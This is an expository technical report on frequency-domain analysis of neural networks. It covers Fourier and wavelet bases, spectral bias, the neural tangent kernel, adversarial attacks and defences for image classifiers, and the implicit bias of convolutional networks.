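# Frequency-domain analysis of neural network vulnerability and architecture

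## Spatial frequency, localised wave patterns and adversarial perturbations

Frequency-domain analysis is the study of how a neural network responds to the wave patterns that make up its input, rather than to single pixels. Researchers apply it mostly to image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "lorry". A classifier can reach the right label through fine patterns that people barely see, and an attacker can make it fail with a change that people do not notice. Both facts concern image detail, which researchers usually measure by frequency.

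The spatial frequency of a wave pattern is the number of times it repeats across an image, measured in cycles per image. Low frequencies carry coarse layout, such as bright sky over dark ground. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur, print and the sharpness of outlines. An octave is a doubling of frequency. Spatial frequency is a property of images and is separate from how fast a network's output changes as its input changes.

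### The Fourier transform on a four-by-four image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each of which extends over the whole image. In the convention of MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, an image $f$ with $N_x$ columns and $N_y$ rows has the coefficients

$$F[k_x,k_y]=\frac{1}{N_xN_y}\sum_{n_x}\sum_{n_y} f[n_x,n_y]\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{k_xn_x}{N_x}+\frac{k_yn_y}{N_y}\right)}$$

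Here $j$ is the square root of −1, and the wave makes $k_x$ cycles across the image and $k_y$ cycles down it. Multiplying the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and averaging gives the coefficient. This is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of the wave and whose angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests fall. Adding up all the waves returns the image exactly.

Take an image of four by four pixels, black (0) except for a white first column (1). Every row reads 1, 0, 0, 0. Nothing changes from top to bottom, so only waves with $k_y=0$ take part:

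| Wave | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Energy (mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0 cycles) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 cycle | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 cycles | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The one-cycle row combines the coefficients at $k_x=1$ and $k_x=-1$. Real-valued images always have such mirror pairs of equal magnitude (University of Toronto slides).

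By Parseval's theorem, the energies of the waves add up to the energy of the image. This holds because the transform is only a change of coordinates. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a rotation and reflection of the original axes, which preserves lengths (up to a constant that depends on the convention). The theorem also applies to the difference between two images, so one can measure the total size of a perturbation in either set of coordinates.

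A spectrum plots the coefficients with zero frequency at the centre. Each coefficient's distance from the centre, $\sqrt{k_x^2+k_y^2}$, is the frequency of its wave, and its angle gives the wave's orientation. The wave at (3, −4) makes three cycles along each row and four along each column, so its distance is 5. The waves of the white column all lie on the horizontal axis, so a vertical line in the image becomes a horizontal line in the spectrum. Rotating the image rotates the spectrum by the same angle. In MIT's examples, a triangle gives three streaks, each perpendicular to one side, and a fingerprint with about 40 ridges gives strong coefficients at a distance of about 40.

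Moving the white column one place to the right leaves every magnitude unchanged and shifts only the phases, by a quarter of a cycle for the one-cycle wave and half a cycle for the two-cycle wave. Phase therefore holds most of a picture's layout. MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 2* (2025) combines the phases of a boat photograph with the magnitudes of a mandrill photograph, and the result still looks like the boat. An edge exists only where waves of many frequencies line up, and shifting one of them can spoil the edge.

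A filter keeps some frequencies and weakens others. A low-pass filter that keeps the constant and the one-cycle wave turns each row into 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, a blurred line with a ripple beside it. A high-pass filter that keeps only the two-cycle wave leaves faint stripes. A band-pass filter keeps a range in between, here the one-cycle wave. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses filters with hard limits like these, setting every coefficient outside a centred square to zero. Hard limits cause the ripple. In MIT's *Inverse Filtering*, a gradual cut-off removes it, though the picture stays blurred. A network given filtered images may therefore be reacting to ripples as well as to missing detail.

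An image can also be filtered without a transform, by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The weights ¼, ½, ¼ turn the row 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 (the image wraps round at its borders). Fleet and Jepson show that, for a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel, these weights multiply the amplitude by $\tfrac12(1+\cos\omega)$. The constant is unchanged, the one-cycle wave is halved and the two-cycle wave vanishes, and the remaining waves add up to 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25. This is a case of the convolution theorem, by which convolution in pixels is equivalent to multiplication in frequencies.

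### Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies

In photographs, power (the squared magnitude of a coefficient) falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ typically around 2 according to *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation. Researchers have described this pattern since at least 1987. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) recounts one explanation, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. The fit in *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives $\alpha=2.46$ for ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of the research on classifiers.

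Low frequencies dominate overwhelmingly per wave but only moderately per octave. At $\alpha=2$, each doubling of frequency cuts the power per wave to a quarter, but the next octave contains four times as many waves, so the octaves carry comparable energy, as noted in the appendix to *SFA* (2026). At ImageNet's steeper slope, each octave carries about 73% of the energy of the one below. An image 256 pixels wide has seven octaves between 1 and 128 cycles. The lowest four fill less than 2% of that part of the frequency plane, yet by this arithmetic they hold 57% of the energy at $\alpha=2$ and about 81% at $\alpha=2.46$ (leaving out average brightness). Any claim about "high-frequency energy" therefore depends on how the bands are drawn. *Beyond Compression* (2026), for instance, divides the spectrum into 12 rings with logarithmically spaced borders, so that the outer bands still contain enough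 signal to measure.

"High" and "low" are often relative too. Yin and colleagues use them by comparison with the spectrum of natural images. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, has equal energy at all frequencies, but they call it high-frequency because natural images have so little energy at high frequencies.

### Why a wave has no location

A single white pixel anywhere in the four-by-four image gives all 16 coefficients the same magnitude of 1/16. Each Fourier wave covers the whole image, so no single wave has a location. The pixel's position can be recovered only from the phases of all the waves together.

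The obvious remedy is to cut the wave short, and the price is precision in frequency. This is the uncertainty principle. If $\sigma_x$ is the spread (standard deviation) of a pattern's energy over position, in image widths, and $\sigma_f$ the spread of its energy over frequency, in cycles per image, then

$$\sigma_x\,\sigma_f \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

A pattern with a spread of a twentieth of the image has a frequency spread of at least 1.6 cycles. A Gabor pattern, which is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, reaches this limit. In a version of the principle for digital images, the number of non-zero pixels times the number of non-zero coefficients is at least the number of pixels in the image. The white column, with four of each, meets that limit exactly.

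In two dimensions the principle applies along each axis, so a striped patch must be long in the direction of its stripes to specify their orientation precisely.

### Wavelets, curvelets and shearlets

Mathematicians have built several localised bases, sets of patterns that each occupy one place and one scale, though some of these sets contain more patterns than a basis needs. Wavelets, the oldest of the three families here, are shifted and rescaled copies of one short oscillating pattern. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, splits the row 1, 0, 0, 0 into an average (0.25 throughout), a coarse difference between halves (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and a fine difference inside the left half (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). If the white column moves to the third place, the fine difference in the right half becomes non-zero instead, so we can tell roughly where the column is from which fine coefficient is non-zero.

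Halving a wavelet's width doubles its frequency and bandwidth, so fine wavelets locate features more precisely in space but resolve frequency less precisely than coarse ones. Wavelets distinguish few directions. Ma and Plonka, in *A Review of Curvelets and Recent Applications*, count three for the classical two-dimensional transform. Fadili and Starck (2010), in *Curvelets and Ridgelets*, stress that this number is the same at every scale and that the wavelets remain roughly as long as they are wide.

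A curvelet is a needle-shaped wave pattern that oscillates across its width and varies smoothly along its length. In *Fast Discrete Curvelet Transforms* (Candès, Demanet and colleagues, 2005), a curvelet at scale $2^{-j}$ is about $2^{-j}$ wide and $2^{-j/2}$ long, so width ≈ length². These proportions suit curved outlines because, over a short stretch, a smooth curve departs from its tangent by an amount proportional to the square of the stretch's length, so the curvelet is just wide enough to contain it. In the spectrum, a curvelet occupies a wedge about one octave deep. The number of directions doubles at every second scale, so the wedges become narrower in angle as frequency rises.

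Shearlets achieve nearly the same result by scaling, shifting and shearing a single pattern. Shearing slides each row of the image sideways in proportion to its vertical position. Unlike most rotations, a shear by whole pixels maps the pixel grid onto itself, which makes shearlets easier to carry over from theory to digital images.

One slanted edge that runs the width of an image shows the difference. Suppose we want to describe it to a precision of 1/64 of that width:

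| System | Building block | What the edge requires at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | Wave across the whole image | Waves along one direction of the spectrum, in step at the edge and cancelling elsewhere |
| Wavelets | Small patch, three directions | About 64 patches in a row, whose directions need not match the edge |
| Curvelets | Needle, many directions | About 8 needles, laid end to end |
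| Shearlets | Sheared needle, many directions | About as many as curvelets |

Theorems support the count. For a smooth image with a jump along a smooth curve, keeping the $m$ largest wavelet coefficients leaves a squared error that falls as $m^{-1}$, while for curvelets Candès and colleagues give a bound of $C(\log m)^3m^{-2}$. Going from 100 terms to 10,000 divides the wavelet error by 100 and the curvelet bound by 1,250. *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations* (Kutyniok, Lemvig and Lim, 2011) treats the corresponding optimality of shearlets for "cartoon-like" images, which have smooth regions with smooth borders. These results concern idealised images, and real texture is messier. Ma and Plonka also acknowledge a practical drawback of curvelets, which is that the discrete transform is highly redundant, with many more coefficients than pixels. Neighbouring curvelets overlap, so a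 large coefficient is weaker evidence about one exact pattern than it would be in an orthogonal basis.

### Networks and the attacks on them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image through a series of layers, most of which perform convolutions. Each convolution uses a kernel, a small grid of weights, often three by three pixels, whose values are set by training. Each kernel is therefore a filter in the sense above, and we can calculate its frequency response. Simple nonlinear steps between the layers, such as replacing negative values with zero, make frequency analysis harder because they create frequencies that were not in their input.

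Pooling shrinks the image inside the network by replacing each small block of values with its average or maximum. Some layers instead keep only every second value. Both methods can cause aliasing, in which high frequencies appear as low ones. For example, keeping every second column of the table's two-cycle wave (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) leaves 0.25, 0.25, which looks like a constant. Blurring the image first prevents this but removes detail.

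A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers mix information between patches using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on what the patches contain. Distant parts of the image can interact in the first layer, whereas a CNN with small kernels needs many layers for that.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, computed to make a model err. Two limits on its size are common. The $\ell_\infty$ limit bounds the largest change to any pixel value, $\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ limit bounds the overall length of $\delta$, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$, so it allows a large change to a few pixels if the others change little.

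The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss $L$, the quantity that training reduces, to find which way to push each pixel so that the model does worse on the true label $y$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit one step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta_t,\,y)\big)$$

The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in the harmful direction, applies $\Pi_\varepsilon$ to clip any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeats this tens of times. For $\ell_2$, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and rescales $\delta$ if its norm exceeds $\varepsilon$. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under perturbations of a stated size. PGD gives an upper bound on this accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed. Corruption robustness is accuracy under noise, blur, fog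 and other changes that are not chosen to fool the model. At each step of adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the current batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly.

Neither size limit favours a frequency in itself. Brightening the whole image by $\varepsilon$ and adding a pixel-wide checkerboard of $\pm\varepsilon$ have the same size under both norms, though they sit at opposite ends of the spectrum. If PGD keeps producing one kind of pattern and not the other, the cause must lie in the network, its training data or the workings of the attack. Such a preference would be hard to see in a list of pixel changes, which has 150,528 entries for a colour image 224 pixels square. The spectrum contains the same information, but changing the basis groups it into bands, orientations and (with wavelets or shearlets) places.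 These groups may match the way a network treats its input better than pixels do, but this has to be tested empirically. The quantity to measure is frequency reliance, the degree to which a trained network's decisions depend on a given band. It remains open whether that reliance causes vulnerability or only accompanies it, and whether the designer of a network should try to change it.

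## Why networks learn slowly varying functions first, and what this implies for robustness

Gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, fits slowly varying functions of the input before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). Xu, Zhang and colleagues call it the frequency principle in *Frequency Principle* (2019). Xu had already described it independently in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018).

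Ordinarily trained image classifiers often lose all their accuracy under adversarial attack. This is puzzling because spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, ought to discourage the rapid changes in output that let a tiny perturbation cause an error. Distinguishing the frequency of the learned function from the frequency of the image resolves most of the puzzle.

### Experiments on sums of sines

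Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. During training, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared each wave with its target. The network learned the waves in order from lowest to highest frequency. The order stayed the same when the 50-cycle wave had ten times the amplitude of the 5-cycle wave, so the network was not simply fixing its largest errors first.

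A further experiment shifted the weights of a trained network in random directions. This degraded the high-frequency waves most, which suggests that a network can express them only if many weights are tuned precisely to one another.

Xu and colleagues found that a network with a single layer of tanh units, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve, also learned $\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x$ from the lowest frequency to the highest. Not all iterative methods follow this order. The Jacobi method, a standard way of solving the equations of physics on a grid, removes high-frequency errors first.

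Nobody can compute the full Fourier transform of the function an image classifier learns, because even an image 28 pixels square has 784 inputs. Xu and colleagues instead smoothed the labels by averaging over similar training images, treated the result as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part, and tracked the error on each. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs 32 pixels square, in ten classes), the low-frequency error fell faster in every network they tried.

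Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the MNIST labels. A slowly varying wave hurt performance on clean validation labels, but a rapidly varying one barely affected the best validation score, because the network learned the digits long before it fitted the wave.

This bias helps only if the true function varies slowly. Xu and colleagues give the parity function as a counterexample. Its value flips whenever any one input flips, and networks that fit the training examples fail on new ones. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the bias is also a nuisance in engineering problems with fine structure.

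### Why high frequencies take longer

Networks learn low frequencies first partly because of the shape of their units. For a tanh unit with input weight $w$, the contribution of frequency $k$ to the gradient includes the factor $\exp(-|\pi k/2w|)$. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reviews this result. At $w=1$, the factor is 0.21 for $\sin x$, 0.009 for $\sin 3x$ and 0.0004 for $\sin 5x$. At $w=5$, it is 0.73, 0.39 and 0.21. Training usually starts from small weights, so almost all of the early learning is of the lowest frequency.

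Because ReLU units have a kink, their spectrum falls as a power of frequency instead of exponentially. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) accordingly describes spectral bias as weaker in ReLU networks. But the units cannot be the only cause of this bias, since *FreIE* (2025) reports it in linear models that forecast time series.

The neural tangent kernel gives a more general account, with actual rates. Let $h(x)$ be the network's output, $\theta$ its weights and $r_i=h(x_i)-y_i$ the error on training example $i$. For the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$ and very small steps at learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate

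$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\sum_j r_j\,\nabla_\theta h(x_j)$$

By the chain rule, the errors then change at the rate

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-\eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta h(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x_j)$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how far a correction at example $j$ also shifts the output at example $i$. In a very wide network $K$ hardly changes during training, so we can treat it as constant. The equation then separates along the eigenvectors of $K$, which are the patterns of error that $K$ merely rescales. If $c_m$ is the amount of pattern $m$ in the error and $\lambda_m$ its eigenvalue,

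$$c_m(t)=c_m(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_m t}$$

Each pattern shrinks independently, and 95% of it has gone after a time $\ln 20/(\eta\lambda_m)\approx 3/(\eta\lambda_m)$.

Take two inputs, A and B, that lie close together but have targets 1 and 0. Similar inputs have similar gradients, so suppose $K$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.98 off it. An error that A and B share has the eigenvalue 1.98. An error of opposite sign at A and B has the eigenvalue 0.02. With $\eta=0.1$, the network removes 95% of the shared error by $t\approx15$ and 95% of the opposite error by $t\approx1{,}500$. If both outputs start at zero, they develop as follows:

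| Training time | Output at A (target 1) | Output at B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 150 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,500 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

By $t=15$ the network gives both inputs roughly the average of their labels. Telling them apart requires an output that changes sharply over a short distance, which takes 99 times as long to learn. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses this kind of ratio between eigenvalues to measure how severe the bias is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the smallest eigenvalue limits the overall speed of training.

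With many inputs spread evenly round a circle, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated that the eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network fall as $1/k^2$ with frequency $k$, so learning time grows as $k^2$ (*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, 2019). The times they measured grew as $k^{1.94}$ for both a two-layer network and a deeper one, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a ten-layer residual network (one with shortcuts between layers). The rule is less accurate when a function mixes frequencies. One network fitted the 4-cycle part of a curve after 50 epochs (passes through the data) but needed about 22,000 to fit the 14-cycle part as well, compared with the roughly 600 that $k^2$ growth would predict.

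A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added before each ReLU) can learn $\cos 4\theta$ but cannot represent $\cos 3\theta$. Architecture can therefore override the usual tendency to learn low frequencies first.

Experiments support this order of learning well, but the exact rates in the proofs are not a safe guide to a large image classifier. The first proofs covered two-layer networks with uniformly distributed inputs, and later work extended them to non-uniform inputs, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). The rates in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) hold only in the "lazy" regime, where $K$ stays nearly constant. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, still limits the kernel explanation to certain situations.

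### A smooth function that responds only to the finest detail

In all these results, frequency describes how fast the output changes as the input moves through the space of possible images. Xu and colleagues call this response frequency and warn that it is not image frequency. This report uses the term function frequency. Function frequency and image frequency coincide when a network takes a position as input and returns the brightness there, because the learned function is then itself an image. They are separate for a classifier, whose input is the whole image.

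A classifier can be a smooth function of its input and still depend only on high-frequency patterns in the image. For example, a linear classifier on a 32×32 grey image can compute $h(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ with 1,024 weights that alternate between $+1/32$ and $-1/32$ like a checkerboard. The squared weights sum to 1, so the weight vector has unit length. The gradient equals this vector everywhere, so the function never bends and is as smooth as a function of that steepness can be. Yet it responds only to the checkerboard, the highest-frequency wave the image can hold, because every other Fourier wave is orthogonal to the weights.

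Now add 8/255 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtract 8/255 from each of the others. This is a standard $\ell_\infty$ limit for attacks on small images when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The output moves by

$$1024\times\frac1{32}\times\frac8{255}\approx1.004$$

A change of the same size with random signs would typically move the function's output by only 0.03. The attack works because a thousand tiny contributions all have the same sign. It doesn't require the function to vary rapidly, so a low-frequency function is not necessarily robust.

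High image frequency does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable, either. If all the weights are $+1/32$, the classifier responds only to average brightness, and brightening every pixel by 8/255 again moves the output by 1.004. But photographs differ far more in average brightness than in checkerboard content. Two photographs whose average brightness differs by 0.1 are 3.2 apart in output, so the attack covers less than a third of that gap. If power falls as $1/f^2$, the checkerboard has 1/512 of the power of a one-cycle wave and about 1/23 of its amplitude. A classifier that relies on the checkerboard therefore has a much smaller gap between its classes, and a perturbation of the same size can easily cross it.

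A function that varies rapidly but depends only on low image frequencies is also fragile. Suppose the output is $\sin(200b)$, where $b$ is average brightness. A brightness change of 8/255 takes it through a complete cycle, and filtering out fine detail would not protect it because the function depends only on the image's zero-frequency component.

### Measuring function frequency in image classifiers

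Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the label-wave test to classifiers with many classes. For each training image, they moved some of the probability from the correct class to the others, with the amount following a wave over the space of images. They then checked whether the network learned the wave. CIFAR-10 networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not fit the fastest ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted fast waves more readily.

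Their other test needs no retraining. They gradually blended one validation image into another, recorded the model's output at typically 50 to 100 points along the way, and took the Fourier transform of those outputs. On CIFAR-10, the outputs of more accurate models varied more slowly between two images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes. The pattern held whether the accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more data or better data augmentation. On ImageNet, the gap between within-class and between-class frequencies also widened during training, though in some models the within-class frequencies rose too.

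A single figure for "the frequency of a network" therefore doesn't show where the function changes, which matters for robustness. A robust classifier should be flat around each image and change steeply in between, which requires some high function frequencies. But measuring along a path between two photographs tests only one direction among thousands, and an attacker would probably choose another. The checkerboard classifier would look perfectly smooth in this test. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues left the study of robust models to future work.

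One experiment in the paper combined the two kinds of frequency by holding the label wave's function frequency fixed and running the wave along different Fourier images. The network fitted the wave more easily along low (but non-zero) image frequencies. The paper offers several possible causes, including the abundance of low frequencies in natural images and the bias that convolution introduces.

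The kernel calculation shows how the data alone could produce such a preference. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that a linear network's kernel is proportional to the product $x\cdot x'$ of two inputs. Its eigenvalues follow the spread of the data along each direction. With power falling as $1/f^2$, a linear classifier learns the right weight for a one-cycle wave 512 times as fast as the weight for the checkerboard. All the candidate functions are equally smooth here, so the difference in speed does not come from spectral bias in the sense of function frequency. This is one reason the literature confuses spatial frequency with function frequency. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025), for instance, reviews results about the spatial frequencies that convolutional networks fit first next to results about function frequency.

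### Does a stronger simplicity bias make a model more robust?

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this on CLIP models, which OpenAI pre-trained on captioned pictures. Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of networks to settle on simple functions. To strengthen it, the researchers smoothed the ReLU units of two CNNs and scaled down the normalisation-layer weights of a ViT. They then fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10.

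The measure of simplicity is the change in output when only the low frequencies of one image are blended towards those of another, divided by the change when only the high frequencies are blended. This ratio measures which image frequencies a network relies on, not how fast its function varies, so the checkerboard classifier would score as extremely complex. For the smaller CNN, ResNet-50, smoothing the units raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.39. The unmodified ViT scored 3.18, a stronger preference for low image frequencies than either CNN showed. The kernel proofs described above do not cover transformers, so the ViT result has no derivation behind it.

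The effect on performance depended on the kind of robustness:

| ResNet-50 | Original units | Smoothest units in the attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | 1.59 | 2.39 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs, same classes) | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy under nine corruptions | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 41.2% | 26.6% |

Milder smoothing gave the best result under corruption, 81.3%. Increasing the ViT's normalisation weights by half, which weakens the bias, raised its accuracy under PGD from 21.7% to 32.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that a stronger bias helps with new data but harms adversarial robustness.

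The harm is less certain than the table suggests. These models had no adversarial training, so they should have almost no accuracy left at this perturbation size (0.03 per pixel). PGD left the original ResNet-50 with 41.2% accuracy, but another gradient attack under the same limit reduced it to 27.5%, so PGD was not finding the worst perturbations. Smoother units may only give an attack better gradients to follow, in which case the original network was not robust either. Accuracy also falls under the stronger attack, from 27.5% to 17.7%, but that attack could have the same problem.

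The paper also claims that a stronger bias improves robustness to transferred attacks, which an attacker computes on one model and uses on another. Its experiment doesn't show this, because it changed only the model that produced the perturbations, not the target. It shows instead that a more strongly biased model produces slightly more effective attacks, with the target's accuracy falling from 55.3% to 53.5%.

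### Phase-shifted adversarial training

In *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the frequency principle to a defence. Using the smoothing method of Xu and colleagues, they observed that adversarial training slows the fitting of the high-frequency part of the labels. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis (2022) found a compatible result for the neural tangent kernel: adversarial training strengthens the bias towards patterns with large eigenvalues.

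Kim and colleagues also prove that the frequency principle holds in adversarial training, in the form of an upper bound. The part of the gradient that comes from function frequencies above $\kappa$ is at most about

$$C\,\max\{N,d^{\,d}\}\,\kappa^{-2s}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of inputs and $s$ the smoothness of the units ($s=1$ for ReLU). The power of $\kappa$ has the right form, but the constant is a serious weakness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and $3072^{3072}$ is a number with more than 10,000 digits. Unless $C$ is correspondingly tiny, the bound places no useful limit on a real image classifier.

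The method builds fast variation into the network. The network has several output heads, and the method multiplies the output of head $m$ by a wave $e^{i\omega_m(x\cdot p)}$, so the head has to learn only a slowly varying function. The direction $p$ is the one along which the training images vary most, which for photographs is close to overall brightness. The method therefore adds high function frequencies along a direction of low image frequency. It draws each $\omega_m$ at random, favouring frequencies at which the outputs for clean and perturbed images differ most.

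On CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and perturbations limited to 8/255, the phase-shifted model kept 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best competing method kept 51.1%, and an undefended network 0.0%. The most similar defence, which also trains on fast single-step attacks but has no phase shift, reached 41.0%, or 44.1% with extra training. On clean images, the phase-shifted model's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 81.8% for the best competing method.

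These gains are real, but they do not show that the frequency principle caused them, because the method also adds extra heads, alternates between two ways of generating attacks, and penalises agreement with an unshifted copy of the network. Its random frequencies also make it harder to attack. Kim and colleagues accounted for this by averaging over the randomness and letting the attacker copy the frequency selection, which lowered accuracy under PGD from 61.5% to 59.5%. A version with the same heads and random draws but frequencies unrelated to the attack would be a better test of the theory.

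### From early learning to vulnerability

At least where the kernel describes training, we can infer that patterns with large eigenvalues are both learned early and hard to disturb. Tsilivis split trained models into kernel features of this kind, and *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

The linear case shows why. If the one-cycle wave and the checkerboard are uncorrelated and predict the label equally well, a fully trained linear model gives the checkerboard 23 times the weight, because it varies 23 times less across photographs. A perturbation along the checkerboard then moves the output 23 times as far as an equal perturbation along the wave. The model also takes 512 times as long to learn the checkerboard, so stopping training early would leave out this fragile feature and whatever accuracy it adds.

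But in this argument the eigenvalues determine the learning order, and they depend on the data and the architecture. For natural images, large eigenvalues tend to correspond to low image frequencies. On other data they may not, and the argument would then imply that networks learn different frequencies first.

Features that a network learns early are also not necessarily reliable. Lim and colleagues studied shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. In one of their datasets, a three-by-three patch appears in the corner of 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 but only 5% of the digits from 5 to 9. The features with the largest eigenvalues responded to the patch and not to the shape of the digit. They also proved that, in linear networks, such shortcuts keep a larger influence on the output after training. A feature like this may withstand small changes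 to every pixel but fail completely when the patch is missing.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case. Each image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied only on the digit and reached 100% accuracy, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%. An attacker needs to change only the digit to fool such a model, whereas a model that used both halves could still use the photograph.

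## How convolution, kernel size and pooling give a network its frequency preferences

Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training images equally well. Gradient descent tends to find one kind of solution, a tendency called its implicit bias. This bias depends on how the weights are arranged into layers. For convolutional networks, it is easiest to describe in terms of frequency, because a convolution multiplies each Fourier coefficient of its input by a number.

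The exact results cover linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between their layers. A linear network of any depth computes a weighted sum of pixels, $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, where the vector $\beta$ combines the weights of all the layers.

### Full-width convolution and sparse spectra

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared two kinds of linear network in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. In the fully connected kind, every unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer below. In the other kind, every layer except the last is a convolution with a kernel as wide as the image. Both kinds can produce any $\beta$, so any difference in the $\beta$ they learn comes from training rather than from a limit on what they can compute.

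The analysis assumes two classes, $y=\pm1$, that some weighted sum separates perfectly. Training then lengthens $\beta$ for ever, since larger outputs always reduce the loss, but its direction settles. For a fully connected network of any depth, it settles on the direction that solves

$$\min_\beta\|\beta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge1\ \text{for every training example } n$$

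For a convolutional network with $L$ layers, the quantity to minimise is different:

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$. With two layers, the penalty is the sum of the Fourier coefficients' magnitudes, which drives many coefficients to exactly zero. With more layers, the penalty pushes them towards zero more strongly, but the theorem then guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the minimum.

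This happens because training on such data implicitly keeps the sum of the squared weights small. In the two-layer convolutional network, each coefficient $\hat\beta_k$ is the product of one coefficient from the kernel and one from the final layer. For a given $|\hat\beta_k|$, the sum of their squared magnitudes is smallest when the two have equal magnitude, which gives $2|\hat\beta_k|$. With $L$ layers, the minimum is $L|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}$.

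Take a single training image with label +1 and coefficients of 2 and 1 on two waves:

| Two-layer network | Weight on the stronger wave | Weight on the weaker wave | Sum of squares | Sum of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Full-width convolution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both solutions give an output of 1, but the convolutional network drops the weaker wave altogether. This effect is stronger in deeper networks. Spreading a $\beta$ of unit length evenly over four waves, instead of putting it all in one, leaves the penalty unchanged in a fully connected network, doubles it in a two-layer convolutional network, and multiplies it by 2.8 in a four-layer one.

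The theorem shows a bias towards using few frequencies, but it doesn't specify whether they are high or low. In the example, the stronger wave survives, and in photographs the stronger waves are mostly low-frequency. The proof also assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients settle in direction, and that images wrap round at their borders. Gunasekar and colleagues expect a related but not identical bias in nonlinear networks.

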